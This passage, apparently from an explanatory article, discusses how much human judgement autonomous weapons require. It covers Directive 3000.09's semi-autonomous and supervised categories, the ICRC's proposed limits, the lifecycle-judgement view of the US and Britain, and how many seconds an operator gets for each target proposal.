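Under Directive 3000.09, the version that needs the operator's consent would probably count as semi-autonomous, because the operator selects each target by approving it. The version that attacks unless the operator vetoes it is an operator-supervised autonomous system. Whether the senior review is required therefore depends on which version the designers choose, not on how long the operator has to decide. A system that demanded an approval every three seconds could avoid the review, although its operator would exercise less judgement than one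 with ten minutes to veto a single attack.

### Limits on use, or judgement at every stage?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has called since 2021 for binding international rules on autonomous weapons. It wants governments to ban those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapons and intervene in time.

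The ICRC reasons that a person who activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The larger the area and the longer the time, the less that person's judgement has to do with any particular attack. Limits would make the ten-aircraft example more manageable. If the commander allowed only attacks on tanks, in five square kilometres of desert, for one hour, a brief look might be enough. A cap of 12 proposals an hour would give the operator five minutes for each.

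These proposals concern weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. A system that requires an operator's approval, even just a hurried click, might fall outside them, so many campaigners ask for "meaningful" human control, including enough time and information for the operator to refuse. There is also no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* points out, so negotiators disagree about what any limits would cover.

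The United States, Britain and some other governments prefer to consider human judgement across a weapon's whole life, including when people design it, test it, write the rules for its use and plan the operation. An officer who spends a day studying a stretch of sea, finds no civilian ships and permits attacks on one class of warship for two hours has made a more informed decision than an operator could make in 30 seconds. These governments also point out that requiring a human decision for every shot could make some defences useless, because the crew of a ship under attack by twenty missiles would not have time to approve each shot.

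This argument is strong when the area is simple and the plan is recent. It is weaker in a town, where a street that was empty during planning may be full of children by the time of the attack. The people who make judgements at an early stage also have to pass them on to the people at later stages, which did not happen before the Patriot shootdowns.

Supporters of more automation reply that it can give people more time per decision. An uncrewed aircraft has no crew in danger, so it can often keep watching while its operator decides. Software can merge duplicate reports and discard proposals near protected sites. If it removed nine out of ten proposals, the operator with ten aircraft would have 12 proposals an hour, or five minutes for each.

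The benefit lasts only if commanders let the operator keep the extra time for each decision. If they assign the operator 100 aircraft instead of ten, the proposals return to 120 an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each. Apart from requiring appropriate judgement, the 2023 directive does not expressly prevent this. A minimum time per decision would prevent it, but a single figure would be too long for missile defence and too short for deciding whether to strike a house with a family inside, so the minimum would have to vary with the type of target and the place.
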